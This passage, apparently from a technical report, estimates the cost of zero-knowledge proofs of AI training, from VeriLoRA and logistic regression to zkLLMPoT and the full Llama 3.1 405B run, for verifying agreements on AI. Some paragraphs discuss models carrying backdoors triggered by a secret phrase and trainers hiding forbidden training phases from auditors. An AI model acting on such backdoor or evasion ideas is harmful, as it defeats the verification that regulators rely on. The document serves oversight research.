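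Other parts of the design use lookups unnecessarily. VeriLoRA uses them to prove that one matrix is the transpose of another. This needs no proof in a sumcheck-based system, because opening the transpose at a point (u, v) is the same as opening the original at (v, u). VeriLoRA also uses lookups for element-by-element products, which sumcheck can prove directly.

Finally, the prover shows that the new small matrices equal the old ones minus the learning rate times their gradients. A run produces one group of proofs for each step. Liao and colleagues do not merge these proofs by recursion, and their protocol does not prove that the batches came from a committed dataset.

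### A step takes about twice as long as a forward pass

Liao and colleagues tested six models on one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each batch contained one example, whose length they do not state. Proving a step took 121.93 seconds for the smallest model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, and 249.38 seconds for the largest, OPT-13B. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds and occupied 136 to 233 megabytes.

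Whether the commitment time recurs at every step depends on what it covers. Liao and colleagues wrote in their first preprint that it covered the intermediate computations, which change at every step. Their final paper gives the same times but attributes them to the model's weights, in which case the time would be spent only once. The later description is more likely to be right, because Xia and colleagues proved a step in 38 seconds with the same code, which is too short to include commitments of this length.

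The final paper also breaks down the proving time by pass, but only in bar charts. The time axes for the forward and backward passes both end at 140 seconds, and the update took less than 0.2 seconds to prove. For OPT-13B, each pass must therefore have taken between 109 and 140 seconds to prove, so proving the whole step took 1.8 to 2.3 times as long as proving the forward pass.

This is the best available measurement of a training multiplier for a large language model, because both times come from the same prover, model and batch. It is consistent with the factor of 2 expected from LoRA's arithmetic and commitments. Proving a complete backward pass could raise the multiplier, since softmax derivatives would add to the backward proof but not to the forward one.

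### Where the proving time goes

Xia and colleagues later measured VeriLoRA with inputs of different lengths. Taotao Wang worked on both papers, so these measurements are not fully independent. The table includes the share of proving time spent opening the frozen weights.

| Model | Tokens | Proving time (s) | Verification (s) | Share for opening frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 64 | 38.0 | 11.6 | 30% |
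| LLaMA-2-7B | 512 | 76.1 | 17.7 | 15% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2,048 | 253 | 39.7 | 5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 64 | 44.7 | 12.8 | 28% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 512 | 94.8 | 20.2 | 13% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 | 327 | 46.9 | 4% |

Opening the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds for the smaller model and 12.4 for the larger one regardless of input length, while the time for everything else grew with the input. For the smaller model, opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 at 2,048. Computing the witness rose from 3.6 to 16 percent of the proving time, or from about 1.4 to 40 seconds. Lookups took 27 to 39 percent of the proving time across the tests, so removing the unnecessary ones could save noticeable time.

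The developers, Liao and colleagues, report a verification time of 2.23 seconds for LLaMA-2-7B, but Xia and colleagues measured 11.6 seconds even for the shortest input.

### Overheads of 137, 1,000 and 11,100

Liao and colleagues say that proving is about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but their measurements show a smaller gap. An ordinary step for LLaMA-3.2-3B took 0.89 seconds and proving it took 121.93 seconds, 137 times as long. For LLaMA-2-7B, an ordinary step took 1.12 seconds, and the ratio must lie between 109 and 223. Adding the time for the one-off commitment to LLaMA-3.2-3B's proving time raises that model's ratio only to 312.

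Xia and colleagues' ratio of 11,100 uses a baseline of 23 milliseconds for 2,048 tokens, which is too short for a LoRA step on the whole 7-billion-parameter model. That step would take at least 180 milliseconds. At 512 tokens their baseline is 8.5 milliseconds, but the arithmetic alone would take 46. At 64 tokens it is 7.6 milliseconds, but just reading the weights from GPU memory once for each pass would take about 14. A single layer could finish in these times, and at 2,048 tokens the GPU would be running at a quarter of its peak rate.

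The proof probably also covers only one layer. Xia and colleagues also timed zkLLM on LLaMA-2-7B and say that this test covered one layer. Opening the commitments took about 12 seconds in that test, at both 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. VeriLoRA uses the same kind of commitment on the same elliptic curve and ran on the same type of GPU. At zkLLM's rate, opening the weights of all 32 layers would take more than six minutes, but VeriLoRA took 11.5 seconds.

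The results for the larger model support the same conclusion. LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers instead of 32, so a proof of the whole model would involve 25 percent more openings, each of a larger matrix, but opening the weights took only 8 percent longer. VeriLoRA could in principle merge openings from many layers, but Liao and colleagues don't describe doing so.

If both times cover one layer, the ratio of 11,100 is a fair comparison, and proving a step for the whole 7-billion-parameter model would take about two and a quarter hours instead of 253 seconds. In that case, opening all the weights would also take longer than committing to them, although it appears far quicker in the published figures. If the proof covers all 32 layers, the ordinary step should be 32 times as long, reducing the overhead to about 350.

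The same doubt affects the developers' results, because Xia and colleagues ran the developers' public code. Liao and colleagues present 122 to 249 seconds as the time for the whole model, which would be 4 to 6 seconds per layer. Xia and colleagues needed 38 seconds for what appears to be one layer with only 64 tokens. Recording both the time and the number of layers in a run would resolve this.

### Why dividing by zkLLM's time gives the wrong answer

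Dividing VeriLoRA's time for a training step by zkLLM's time for a forward pass does not give a valid training multiplier, even though both systems use sumcheck, similar lookup arguments and elliptic-curve commitments, and both ran on A100s. zkLLM's developers report 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens. VeriLoRA took 249 seconds for OPT-13B in its developers' tests and 327 seconds for LLaMA-2-13B in the later tests. The ratio is 0.3 or 0.4, but a true multiplier must be at least 1 because a training step includes a forward pass.

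In the later measurements for the 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 47.8 seconds to prove one layer, while VeriLoRA took 253 seconds to prove either one layer or all 32. The per-layer ratio of VeriLoRA's time to zkLLM's is therefore 5.3 if the 253 seconds cover one layer and 0.17 if they cover 32. Neither ratio isolates the added cost of proving training, because the tests ran on different servers and VeriLoRA uses additional lookups.

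Comparing VeriLoRA's forward and backward passes with each other avoids this problem, because the times for both passes cover the same layers, whether that means one layer or all of them.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, proving a step with inputs of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Unlike VeriLoRA, the paper's system also proves AdamW updates and the origin of each batch. Hiding which examples the trainer used added 6.4 percent to the proving time.

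Raising the precision from 14 to 20 fractional bits also increased the time only slightly, from 16.8 to 18.9 seconds, whereas ZkAudit's time nearly doubled with each additional bit. The fixed-point arithmetic and approximate softmax raised perplexity by 2.2 percent at rank 8 compared with ordinary LoRA training.

The system merges the step proofs recursively in a tree, so several GPUs can work at the same time. In Kaizen, by contrast, each proof must check the one before. Merging 10,000 proofs took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, or about 0.05 seconds per step. Proving the steps one after another would take 47 hours at rank 8, so merging adds only about 0.3 percent to the proving time. It also reduces the step proofs from 2.2 gigabytes to 2.6 megabytes, and the time to verify them from 76 seconds to 0.13 seconds.

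These figures are hard to apply to training a large model, because the paper never names the base model or gives its size. The results also suggest that the proof may not fully cover the frozen weights. At rank 8, the added matrices are a tiny part of a model with billions of parameters, so doubling the rank should hardly change the total work, but the proving time rose by 86 percent. The paper also describes the proof's size as proportional to the number of trainable parameters plus a term for attention, with no term for multiplying activations by frozen weights.

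The paper's count of constraints, the equations that the proof enforces, raises the same question. The count is a few million per step for rank 8 and moderate input lengths. But in a model 4,096 wide, a single layer's output for 2,048 tokens already contains 8.4 million numbers, and the stated batch size is 64 sequences. The paper also says that gradients pass through "fixed frozen Jacobians", meaning fixed tables of derivatives. In a transformer, those derivatives depend on the activations, so they change even when the weights are fixed.

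Some of the training figures are also inconsistent. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, not 10,000, and the limits on different kinds of data allow only 15,600 examples per pass in total. The result for recursion may still be a useful estimate, because the work of merging proofs depends little on what they prove. But the 16.8 seconds per step is not a reliable estimate of the time per step for a model of VeriLoRA's size.

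### Why pretraining remains much harder

Pretraining changes every weight at each step, so the prover cannot reuse its commitment to them. VeriLoRA took 232 seconds to commit to LLaMA-2-7B's weights. At that rate, committing to the new weights and Adam's two running averages would add nearly 12 minutes to every step, though this would be a small part of the total proving time for a batch of several million tokens.

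The prover would also have to prove the gradient of every weight matrix, which adds back the third matrix product that LoRA avoids. Rounding errors could build up in all the weights, not only in the added matrices as with LoRA.

The largest difference between fine-tuning and pretraining is the amount of data. If VeriLoRA's 253 seconds cover the whole 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on 10,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, one per step, would take 29 days to prove on one GPU. LLaMA-2-7B was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, which would take about 7,800 years to prove at the same rate, even without the additional work for changing weights. If the 253 seconds cover only one layer, the figures rise to two and a half years and 250,000 years.

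*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* acknowledges that even fine-tuning all the weights "remains expensive to prove", and includes only limited tests on slices of the original matrices. A LoRA proof can show that a trainer adapted a committed model on committed data, but the commitment only fixes the frozen weights and doesn't show how they were obtained.

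## Logistic regression and zkLLMPoT: proving the finished model instead of the steps

VeriLoRA and the image-network systems prove training steps. Proving every step from the initial weights to the final ones gives a whole-run proof. An outcome proof covers only the finished model, so the computation it requires doesn't grow with the number of steps. Researchers have proved logistic regression training in both ways. A proof about the final weights can largely replace a proof of the steps for this simple model, but not for deep networks.

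### Proving logistic regression step by step

Logistic regression estimates the probability that a record belongs to a particular one of two classes, such as the probability that a borrower will default. It multiplies each feature of the record by a weight, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns the sum z into a number between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to a neural network with a single neuron.

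*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes a proof of training for a logistic regression model on a 4-gigabyte dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The protocol has three phases. The offline phase needs neither the data nor the model, so the prover can complete it in advance. The data phase uses the data but not the model and takes the prover close to an hour. The online phase uses both and takes the prover under 10 minutes. The verifier needs a few seconds for the data phase and under half a minute for the online phase. The whole proof is smaller than 350 megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the dataset.

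The protocol combines two kinds of proof. Succinct proofs are small and quick to verify, but producing one for a computation as large as training takes too long. In the other kind, MPC-in-the-head, the prover simulates several parties computing on shares of the secret data, commits to what each party saw, and lets the verifier inspect what a random selection of them saw. This is much faster for the prover, but the proof grows with the computation. Garg and colleagues therefore compress the training data, the largest part, with polynomial commitments and use MPC-in-the-head for the rest. The prover also doesn't have to hold the whole computation in memory.

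In slides titled *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, the same researchers report that training takes 2 to 3 seconds without a proof, and that proving it takes about an hour on a single processor thread, or 1,200 to 1,800 times as long. Policharla (2024), in a summary also titled *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gives an overhead of about 4,000 times, possibly because that figure includes the offline phase.

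A more recent protocol, from Sharma's (2026) master's thesis *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, uses sumcheck instead. Sharma reports that each step takes about 3 seconds to prove and produces about 80 kilobytes of proof, for batches of up to 256 records with 23 features. At that rate, 1,000 steps take about 50 minutes to prove and produce about 80 megabytes of proofs. Smaller batches don't help much, because the sumchecks run over the whole dataset at every step.

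Both protocols replace the sigmoid with an approximation. Sharma uses ½ + z/4 − z³/48 for a score z. The error exceeds 0.03 once the score passes about 1.8, although Sharma states that it stays below 0.03 for scores from −5 to 5. At a score of 5, the formula gives −0.85 where the sigmoid gives 0.99. The proof would certify training with this formula even if the scores grew so large that the training no longer resembled logistic regression.

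### Proving that the weights are near the optimum

Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), prove that the final weights are close to the best possible ones, without proving each training step. The training data and loss function determine a loss L(w) for any weights w, and training searches for the weights that minimise it. For logistic regression, the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. If the bowl also curves upwards by at least some positive amount m in every direction (m-strong convexity), it has a single lowest point, at w*.

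The slope at w* is zero. In one dimension, it changes by at least m for every unit of distance from w*, so at distance d it must be at least m·d. A small slope therefore means a small distance. The same holds for any number of weights:

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ ÷ m,

where ∇L is the gradient over the full dataset and the bars denote length. For example, L(w) = 2(w − 3)² has the slope 4(w − 3), so m is 4. At w = 3.01 the slope is 0.04, and dividing by 4 gives 0.01, which is the exact distance to the optimum at 3. The verifier can work out this bound without knowing where the optimum is.

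The bound requires a value for m, which in general depends on the unknown optimum. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by using L2 regularization, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss and is a standard way to discourage large weights. This term curves upwards by λ everywhere, so m is at least λ, and the verifier can safely divide by λ instead. In the example, a verifier who knew only that m was at least 1 would get a bound of 0.04, which is looser but still true.

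The prover commits to the data and the weights w, and proves that ‖∇L(w)‖ ÷ λ is at most a small ε. The proof needs only one gradient computation over the dataset, however many passes the training made. It also avoids the floating-point problem that affects proofs of individual training steps, because the trainer can use any hardware, number format or algorithm that ends near the optimum.

Rounding inside the proof could still make the gradient look smaller than it is. Tan and colleagues prevent this with interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every value. They also use two approximations of the sigmoid, one always below the true curve and one always above it. The bound therefore remains true despite rounding, though it may be looser. In their tests of logistic regression, the proved distances were between 0.0073 and 0.0084. The actual distances were much smaller,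 because nearly all of the proved distance came from the sigmoid approximations.

A bound on the weights also limits how far the model's predictions can be from the optimal model's. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so for a record x the two predicted probabilities differ by at most ¼·‖x‖·ε. With ε = 0.01 and ‖x‖ = 10, the difference is at most 0.025.

The argument works for any convex loss with an L2 penalty. Tan and colleagues tested logistic regression and support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. A few neural networks, including some with two layers, can also be reformulated as convex problems, but the researchers acknowledge their technique does not apply to networks like the one whose training Kaizen proves.

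### How much faster the near-optimum proof is

Tan and colleagues report that their proof for logistic regression needs up to 246 times fewer logical operations than proving 1,000 passes through the data step by step. The factor is not 1,000 because the intervals make their single pass about four times as much work as an ordinary one. For proof systems where work is measured in multiplications instead of logical operations, the estimated reduction is only 3.7 to 4.6 times, probably because intervals require many comparisons, which take many multiplications to express.

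Proving the finished model for 246,013 health records with 121 features took 4.89 hours. Tan and colleagues estimate from Garg and colleagues' published results that the earlier protocol, which proves the training steps, would need about 145 hours for 1,000 passes through a similar dataset, roughly 30 times as long. That is 8.7 minutes per pass, so proving the steps would be faster for training runs of fewer than about 34 passes. The estimate is rough because the two protocols use different proof systems.

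The near-optimum proof also requires far more communication. One side must send 106 gigabytes for the health dataset, while Garg and colleagues' proof is under 350 megabytes for a dataset with nine times as many numbers.

Proving the finished model was meant to save time and also to keep trainers from exploiting their choice of random seed. A trainer who can choose the seed can train a model many times and prove only the run with the most convenient result. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models with different seeds on each of five datasets. For up to 13.5 percent of the predictions that the reference model made with some confidence, at least one seed produced the opposite answer. When they instead sampled 1,000 models within 0.01 of the optimum, no confident prediction changed in any of them. ZkAudit partly addresses the seed problem by taking the order of the data from public random bits.

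The attack may depend on incomplete training, though. In another experiment in the same paper, 1,000 models trained on one of these datasets all came within 0.00001 of the optimum. Changing the seed could hardly affect a confident prediction from models that close, so the models in the attack must have been much further from the optimum.

### Why the argument fails for deep networks

The loss of a deep network has many local minima. An example with one weight is L(w) = (w² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1. The slope is also zero at 0, which is a local maximum. A verifier who learns only that the slope is zero cannot tell which of these three points the trainer reached.

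Regularization doesn't solve this. Adding 2w² is just enough to make the example convex, but the sum is w⁴ + 1, whose only minimum is at 0, so neither of the original solutions is still a minimum.

In a neural network, many different weight settings compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged, and a layer of 1,024 neurons can be ordered in more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ ways. Distance from "the" optimum therefore has no clear meaning. A trainer can also reach a low loss with different data or a different procedure.

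Later experiments by some of the same researchers show how little the gradient reveals. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of image networks, one sound and one faulty, that were equally accurate on the test images. In one pair, the faulty network learned from data in which 10 percent of the labels were wrong. The researchers then computed both networks' gradients on the clean data, as a trainer hiding the corrupted data would. The sound network's gradient length, adjusted for the size of the weights, was 99 percent of the faulty one's. In another pair, the faulty network had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its answers, and the sound network's adjusted length was 59 percent of the faulty one's.

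The gradient over a full dataset is an average, so opposing gradients cancel. If one example has a gradient of 5 and another has −5, the average is zero although the network fits neither example well. The researchers instead take a few small steps on random batches and measure how much the gradients fluctuate. The sound network's fluctuation was 18 percent of the faulty network's when the fault was wrong labels, and 6 percent when it was a backdoor.

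They estimate that proving this measurement for VGG-11 would take 89 minutes, compared with 118,671 hours, or 13.5 years, for proving 150 passes of training step by step. They extrapolated both figures from Kaizen's published times. Large fluctuations are a statistical warning sign, but unlike a step-by-step proof, a normal result doesn't show which data or procedure the trainer used. The researchers note that it can be impossible to detect every deviation.

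### zkLLMPoT: commit first, test afterwards

zkLLMPoT applies an outcome proof to language models and avoids the question of an optimum altogether. It proves how well a committed model predicts text that an auditor has chosen. The name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, but Garg and colleagues use that term for a proof that a model came from running a declared algorithm on committed data. *zkLLMPoT* explicitly leaves the backward pass and the optimizer out of the statement.

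First the auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and the range of values that counts as a pass. The trainer then commits to the weights, and the auditor sends the test text only after that. The trainer runs the model on the text, commits to the intermediate values and proves the result. The proof works much as it does in zkLLM.

The usual loss for a language model is the sum of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model assigns to each correct next token. If a model assigns two correct tokens probabilities of ½ and ¼, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08, or 1.04 per token. A model that predicts the text better has a lower loss.

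The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test text, so the trainer cannot train on that text unless they guess it in advance. A well-known public benchmark would therefore be a poor choice. The auditor also needs new text for every new model, because each test reveals the old text to the trainer. Anyone who relies on the result later has to trust that the auditor chose the text after the commitment.

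The auditor can replace the loss with another measure, such as the difference in loss between texts about two groups of people or the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, without changing the rest of the proof. The proof can also compare the model with an earlier committed version, which could help a customer who paid for fine-tuning. In published results that *zkLLMPoT* cites, adapting a model to biomedical text lowered its loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested both kinds of text would see both changes.

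### What zkLLMPoT's proofs cost

The published costs for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters are for a single text of 512 tokens on an A100 GPU:

| Model | One-off commitment (s) | Proving (s) | Verification (s) | Proof size (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 175 | 58.8 | 0.43 | 17.0 |
| Llama-1.1B | 138 | 53.2 | 0.42 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 | 42.4 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 | 41.0 | 0.41 | 16.9 |

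Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so it would take about half an hour for a model of that size, but it only has to be done once.

All of these proving times are estimates, not timings of a whole-model proof. The researchers measured each operation separately, on synthetic numbers with the right dimensions, and added up the times according to how often each model uses it. In the comparison across model sizes, which includes the figure of 131 seconds, they measured the matrix products directly but interpolated the times for the non-linear functions and estimated part of the opening time from other measurements. Xia and colleagues therefore list the results as times for the "covered operators" only. A complete proof could take longer, particularly if the totals leave out the commitments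 to intermediate values, which the trainer has to make again for every audit.

The totals are still plausible. At 13 billion parameters, they amount to about 20 picoseconds per parameter and token, compared with 30 for zkLLM, whose GPU code zkLLMPoT reuses. Softmax takes 56 to 64 percent of the proving time for the smaller models, while the matrix products with the weights take only 4 to 6 seconds. Proving time therefore grows slowly with model size, and a model with 104 times as many parameters takes only 8.3 times as long to prove. Longer texts would take longer to prove, because the work for softmax grows with the square of the text length.

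One text of 512 tokens is a small sample, and texts vary in difficulty. Testing 100 texts separately would take 1.1 to 1.6 hours for the smaller models and 3.6 hours for the largest. Faster inference provers could reduce this time considerably, since the proof covers only a forward pass with fixed weights. At FlashProve's rate for large batches, each text would take about 4 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters.

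### Compute, data and forbidden training phases

An outcome proof cannot show how much compute the trainer used. Two developers can reach the same loss with very different numbers of operations if one has better data or a better training method, and a developer who copied someone else's weights needs hardly any. A developer can also commit to a weak model and keep a stronger one secret. So a regulator could not use a proof of the loss to check whether a run stayed below a limit such as 10²⁵ operations.

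zkLLMPoT also can't establish which data the trainer used. It can prove a model's exact loss on a disputed passage, and an unusually low loss is a common sign that the model memorized the passage. But the loss can also be low because the passage is predictable or resembles other texts. Sharma points out that measuring the rate of false alarms requires a comparison model trained on the same data minus the passage, which an outside auditor can't produce.

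Sharma's own protocol combines step proofs with a check of each training record against another party's committed dataset. The check takes 4.5 milliseconds and adds 20 kilobytes per record. The training proof and the record check use separate commitments, and the protocol does not yet prove that both contain the same data.

Finally, an outcome proof cannot rule out a forbidden training phase. Suppose an agreement bans training a model to attack computer networks. A developer could do this anyway, then continue ordinary training until the loss on general text was back to normal. The auditor could test for the banned ability, but a model with a backdoor might show it only in response to a secret phrase. A whole-run proof would cover the forbidden steps if it started from weights the verifier could check, such as random weights generated from a public seed. Otherwise the developer could do the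 forbidden training first and present the result as the initial weights.

Some guarantees concern how a model was trained, so their proofs have to cover the training steps. Differentially private training limits each example's influence on the gradient and adds random noise, which makes it hard to infer from the model whether a particular person's data were included. Inspecting the final weights can't prove that the trainer added noise, because training without it could have produced the same weights. According to *zkLLMPoT*, an earlier system, Confidential-DPproof, took 100 hours to prove such training for a logistic regression with 41,000 parameters. Xia and colleagues list a newer system, VeriDP, as taking 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core for networks of up to 11.2 million parameters. At 8.5 seconds per example, proving one pass through the 50,000 training images of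 CIFAR-10 would take almost five days.

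## Llama 3.1 405B: what a proof of the whole training run would cost

No one has yet proved a single pretraining step of a frontier language model, so any estimate for proving a whole run is an extrapolation from much smaller proofs. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is a good basis for an estimate because Meta published its size, hardware and batch sizes.

Proving the whole training run of Llama 3.1 405B would cost roughly $5 billion to $13 billion at the speed of the 2026 inference provers, or 50 to 130 times as much as the training itself. This assumes that the same methods could prove a backward pass about as efficiently as a forward pass, which no one has tried.

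### The run

According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers, and its training budget was 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations per second, or 41 percent of its peak rate. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, says the model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training would take 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the budget.

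Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them to 8 million after 252 million tokens, and doubled them again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. The whole run therefore took about 1.1 million steps, some 760,000 of them at the largest batch size. (The learning-rate schedule allowed for 1.2 million.)

Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces a model card that lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for training the 405-billion-parameter model, or about 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. The arithmetic alone would take 26 million GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations per second per GPU. Interruptions and less efficient phases of training probably explain some of the difference.

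Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that published estimates of the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B range from $60 million to $120 million. The estimates below use their budget of $100 million, or $3.24 per GPU-hour.

### Multiplying the budget by an overhead

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a proof is to multiply the training budget by a proof overhead. Published overheads differ so much that the estimates range from $5 billion to $50 trillion. The highest overhead comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways for states to check each other's compliance with rules on AI.

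| Overhead | What it compares | Extrapolated cost of proving the run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Sable and its own integer engine, including text generation | $5 billion |
| 130 | Sable and 16-bit software that only reads the prompt | $13 billion |
| 1,000 | VeriLoRA and ordinary fine-tuning, in its developers' words | $100 billion |
| 11,100 | VeriLoRA and a much shorter baseline from Xia and colleagues | $1.1 trillion |
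| 500,000 | zkLLM and ordinary inference, as estimated by Baker and colleagues | $50 trillion |

The overhead of 130 is the most suitable of these, because its baseline, like a training step, involves no token-by-token generation.

VeriLoRA's overheads come from training steps, which is an advantage, but they are unreliable. Its developers' own timings give a ratio of 137, which would reduce the cost of proving Meta's run to about $14 billion. Even a correct overhead would only give the cost of a proof before Sable and FlashProve.

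### The source of the 500,000

Baker and colleagues give their figure in a footnote, as a back-of-the-envelope estimate for inference based on one system, zkLLM. They take the 803 seconds that zkLLM needed for a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU and treat this as the time to prove one token. They compare it with a benchmark in which the same type of GPU ran the same model without a proof at 668 tokens per second. Multiplying 803 by 668 gives a slowdown of about 536,000 times, which they round to 500,000.

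However, the 803 seconds cover 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. With this correction, the overhead is about 260, and the extrapolated cost falls from $50 trillion to $26 billion.

The corrected overhead is probably too low for training. At 668 tokens per second, the A100 runs at only about 6 percent of its peak computing rate, which suggests that the benchmark measured text generation. At half its peak rate, it could process about 6,000 tokens per second, which would raise the overhead to about 2,350 and the cost to $235 billion. Either way, an overhead of 500,000 was far too high even for zkLLM.

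Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have since cited the figure as an estimate of training overhead, although the calculation behind it includes no backward pass or weight update.

Baker and colleagues also object that existing proofs don't hide a model's architecture, which many developers regard as a trade secret. The provers considered here still have this problem, because the verifier has to know which equations the proof enforces, and those equations reveal the number and sizes of the layers. This wouldn't matter for Llama, whose architecture is public.

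Yonadav Shavit, who proposed in 2023 that governments monitor AI chips to verify compliance with rules on large-scale training, wrote that such proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of gradient updates on models with billions of parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote this passage. It was a fair description at the time, but it is too old to be evidence about costs in 2026.

### Counting operations at Sable's speed

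A second method divides the number of operations in the run by the number a prover can handle per second, so it doesn't require choosing a baseline.

Sable proves a pass of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32.5 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds. Counting 2 operations per parameter per token, that is about 2.9 × 10¹² operations per second. Each of Meta's H100s performed operations at about 140 times that rate. Proving the training run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations at Sable's speed would take about 3.7 billion GPU-hours and cost about $9 billion at the $2.50 per hour that Solberg assumes.

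Other published timings give similar results:

| Basis | Proved operations per second | Extrapolated GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, one sequence | 0.07 trillion | 160 billion |
| Sable, one sequence | 2.9 trillion | 3.7 billion |
| Sable, four sequences together | 4.2 trillion | 2.5 billion |
| FlashProve, 24 requests together | 3.6 trillion | 2.9 billion |

Proving four sequences together lowers Sable's cost to about $6.3 billion, because the sequences share the work on the weights. Based on the two timings, this shared work appears to take about 39 seconds, and each sequence adds about 53. With thousands of sequences in a batch, the shared part would be negligible and the cost would fall to about $5.3 billion. FlashProve would need 2.9 billion H100 hours, which would cost $9.5 billion at $3.24 per hour. That is the only estimate here based on a fast prover that also hides the weights.

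The agreement with the first method suggests the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent evidence, because both methods use Sable's timings and assume that proving a training step takes three times as long as proving a forward pass. The commitment counts for large batches suggest a multiplier closer to 2, which would lower the estimate from $9 billion to $6 billion if commitments and lookups take most of the proving time.

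Llama's shape should also help slightly. Its layers are about three times as wide as those of Sable's test model, Qwen2.5-32B. The number of activations grows with the width of a layer and the number of weights grows with the square of the width, so Llama has about half as many activations per parameter. Attention offsets some of this advantage because Meta trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, twice as long as Sable's 4,096. As a result, both models have about the same number of attention scores per parameter and token.

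### The optimizer is a minor cost

At every step, the prover must commit to 405 billion new weights and twice as many Adam averages, or about 1.2 trillion numbers, but at Meta's batch size this adds little to the total work of proving the step.

Solberg reports that Sable's proof for 16,384 tokens involves about 6 × 10¹¹ committed numbers and takes 398 seconds. This is 0.66 nanoseconds per number, including the sumchecks and lookups. At that rate, the weights and averages would take about 800 GPU-seconds per step. FlashProve's one-off commitment to a model with 400 billion weights takes 39 minutes, or 5.8 nanoseconds per weight. At that slower rate, the weights and averages would take about 7,100 GPU-seconds per step.

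Running a training step on 16 million tokens without proving it takes about 97,000 GPU-seconds, or 6 seconds on all 16,384 GPUs. Proving the step's forward and backward passes at Sable's speed would take about 13.5 million GPU-seconds. Committing to the weights and averages would add only 0.05 percent to the proving time, even at FlashProve's slower rate.

The conclusion also holds if training needs much more precision than inference. Splitting each of these numbers across four field elements would raise the slower estimate to about 28,000 GPU-seconds, or 0.2 percent of the time to prove the step. The proof also has to cover the update's arithmetic, including square roots, divisions and rounding. If that required 100 helper values per weight, it would add about 27,000 GPU-seconds at Sable's rate, or another 0.2 percent.

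For a batch of one 8,192-token sequence, by contrast, proving the passes would take about 6,900 GPU-seconds. Committing to the weights and averages would add 12 to 103 percent to that.

### Training accurately in integers

The most serious doubt about these estimates is whether a developer could train such a model in a number format that a fast prover can handle. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3 percent higher perplexity than the original after a single conversion, while a training run would round its weights and averages 1.1 million times.

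Large training runs are sensitive to rounding. Meta compared the loss under different ways of dividing the work among GPUs and found several numerical problems that affected stability. It then summed gradients in 32-bit floating point, both within each GPU and across GPUs, although the matrix products ran in 16 bits. An 8-bit integer format would be a much larger change than the ones that affected stability in Meta's training.

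The long sums in the weight gradients would overflow Sable's 31-bit field, but they are easier to deal with, at least in terms of cost. If the prover split each sum over 16 million tokens into blocks of 4,096, it would have to commit to about 3,900 partial sums for each of the 405 billion weights. At Sable's rate, this would add about 8 percent to the proof. Blocks of 32,768 tokens, the length of Sable's longest sums in linear layers, would add only 1 percent. FlashProve's 64-bit field could hold the whole sum.

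None of this shows that a model trained with integer arithmetic would learn as well as the original. If integer training needed 20 percent more tokens to reach the same quality, the plain run and the proof would both cost 20 percent more. If it never reached that quality, developers would have little reason to use it, whatever the proof cost.

Apart from its use in the proof, integer training would let a trainer repeat a step exactly on a different number of GPUs, because integer additions give the same result in any order.

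### Memory and communication

Sable commits to 83 billion numbers for a forward pass of 4,096 tokens. Scaling this by parameters and tokens gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ numbers for the forward pass of one Llama step, or 16 petabytes at four bytes each. Meta's storage system for the run could hold 240 petabytes, so these numbers would fill it in 15 steps. The prover would have to recompute each layer's values when it needs them, as Sable does.

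For a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, the forward values of just one Llama layer could take up about 66 gigabytes. The layer's 3.2 billion weights, with their gradients and averages, would need another 51 gigabytes. The total exceeds the 96 gigabytes of memory on Sable's GPU, so the prover would have to divide the layer among several GPUs or process it in smaller pieces.

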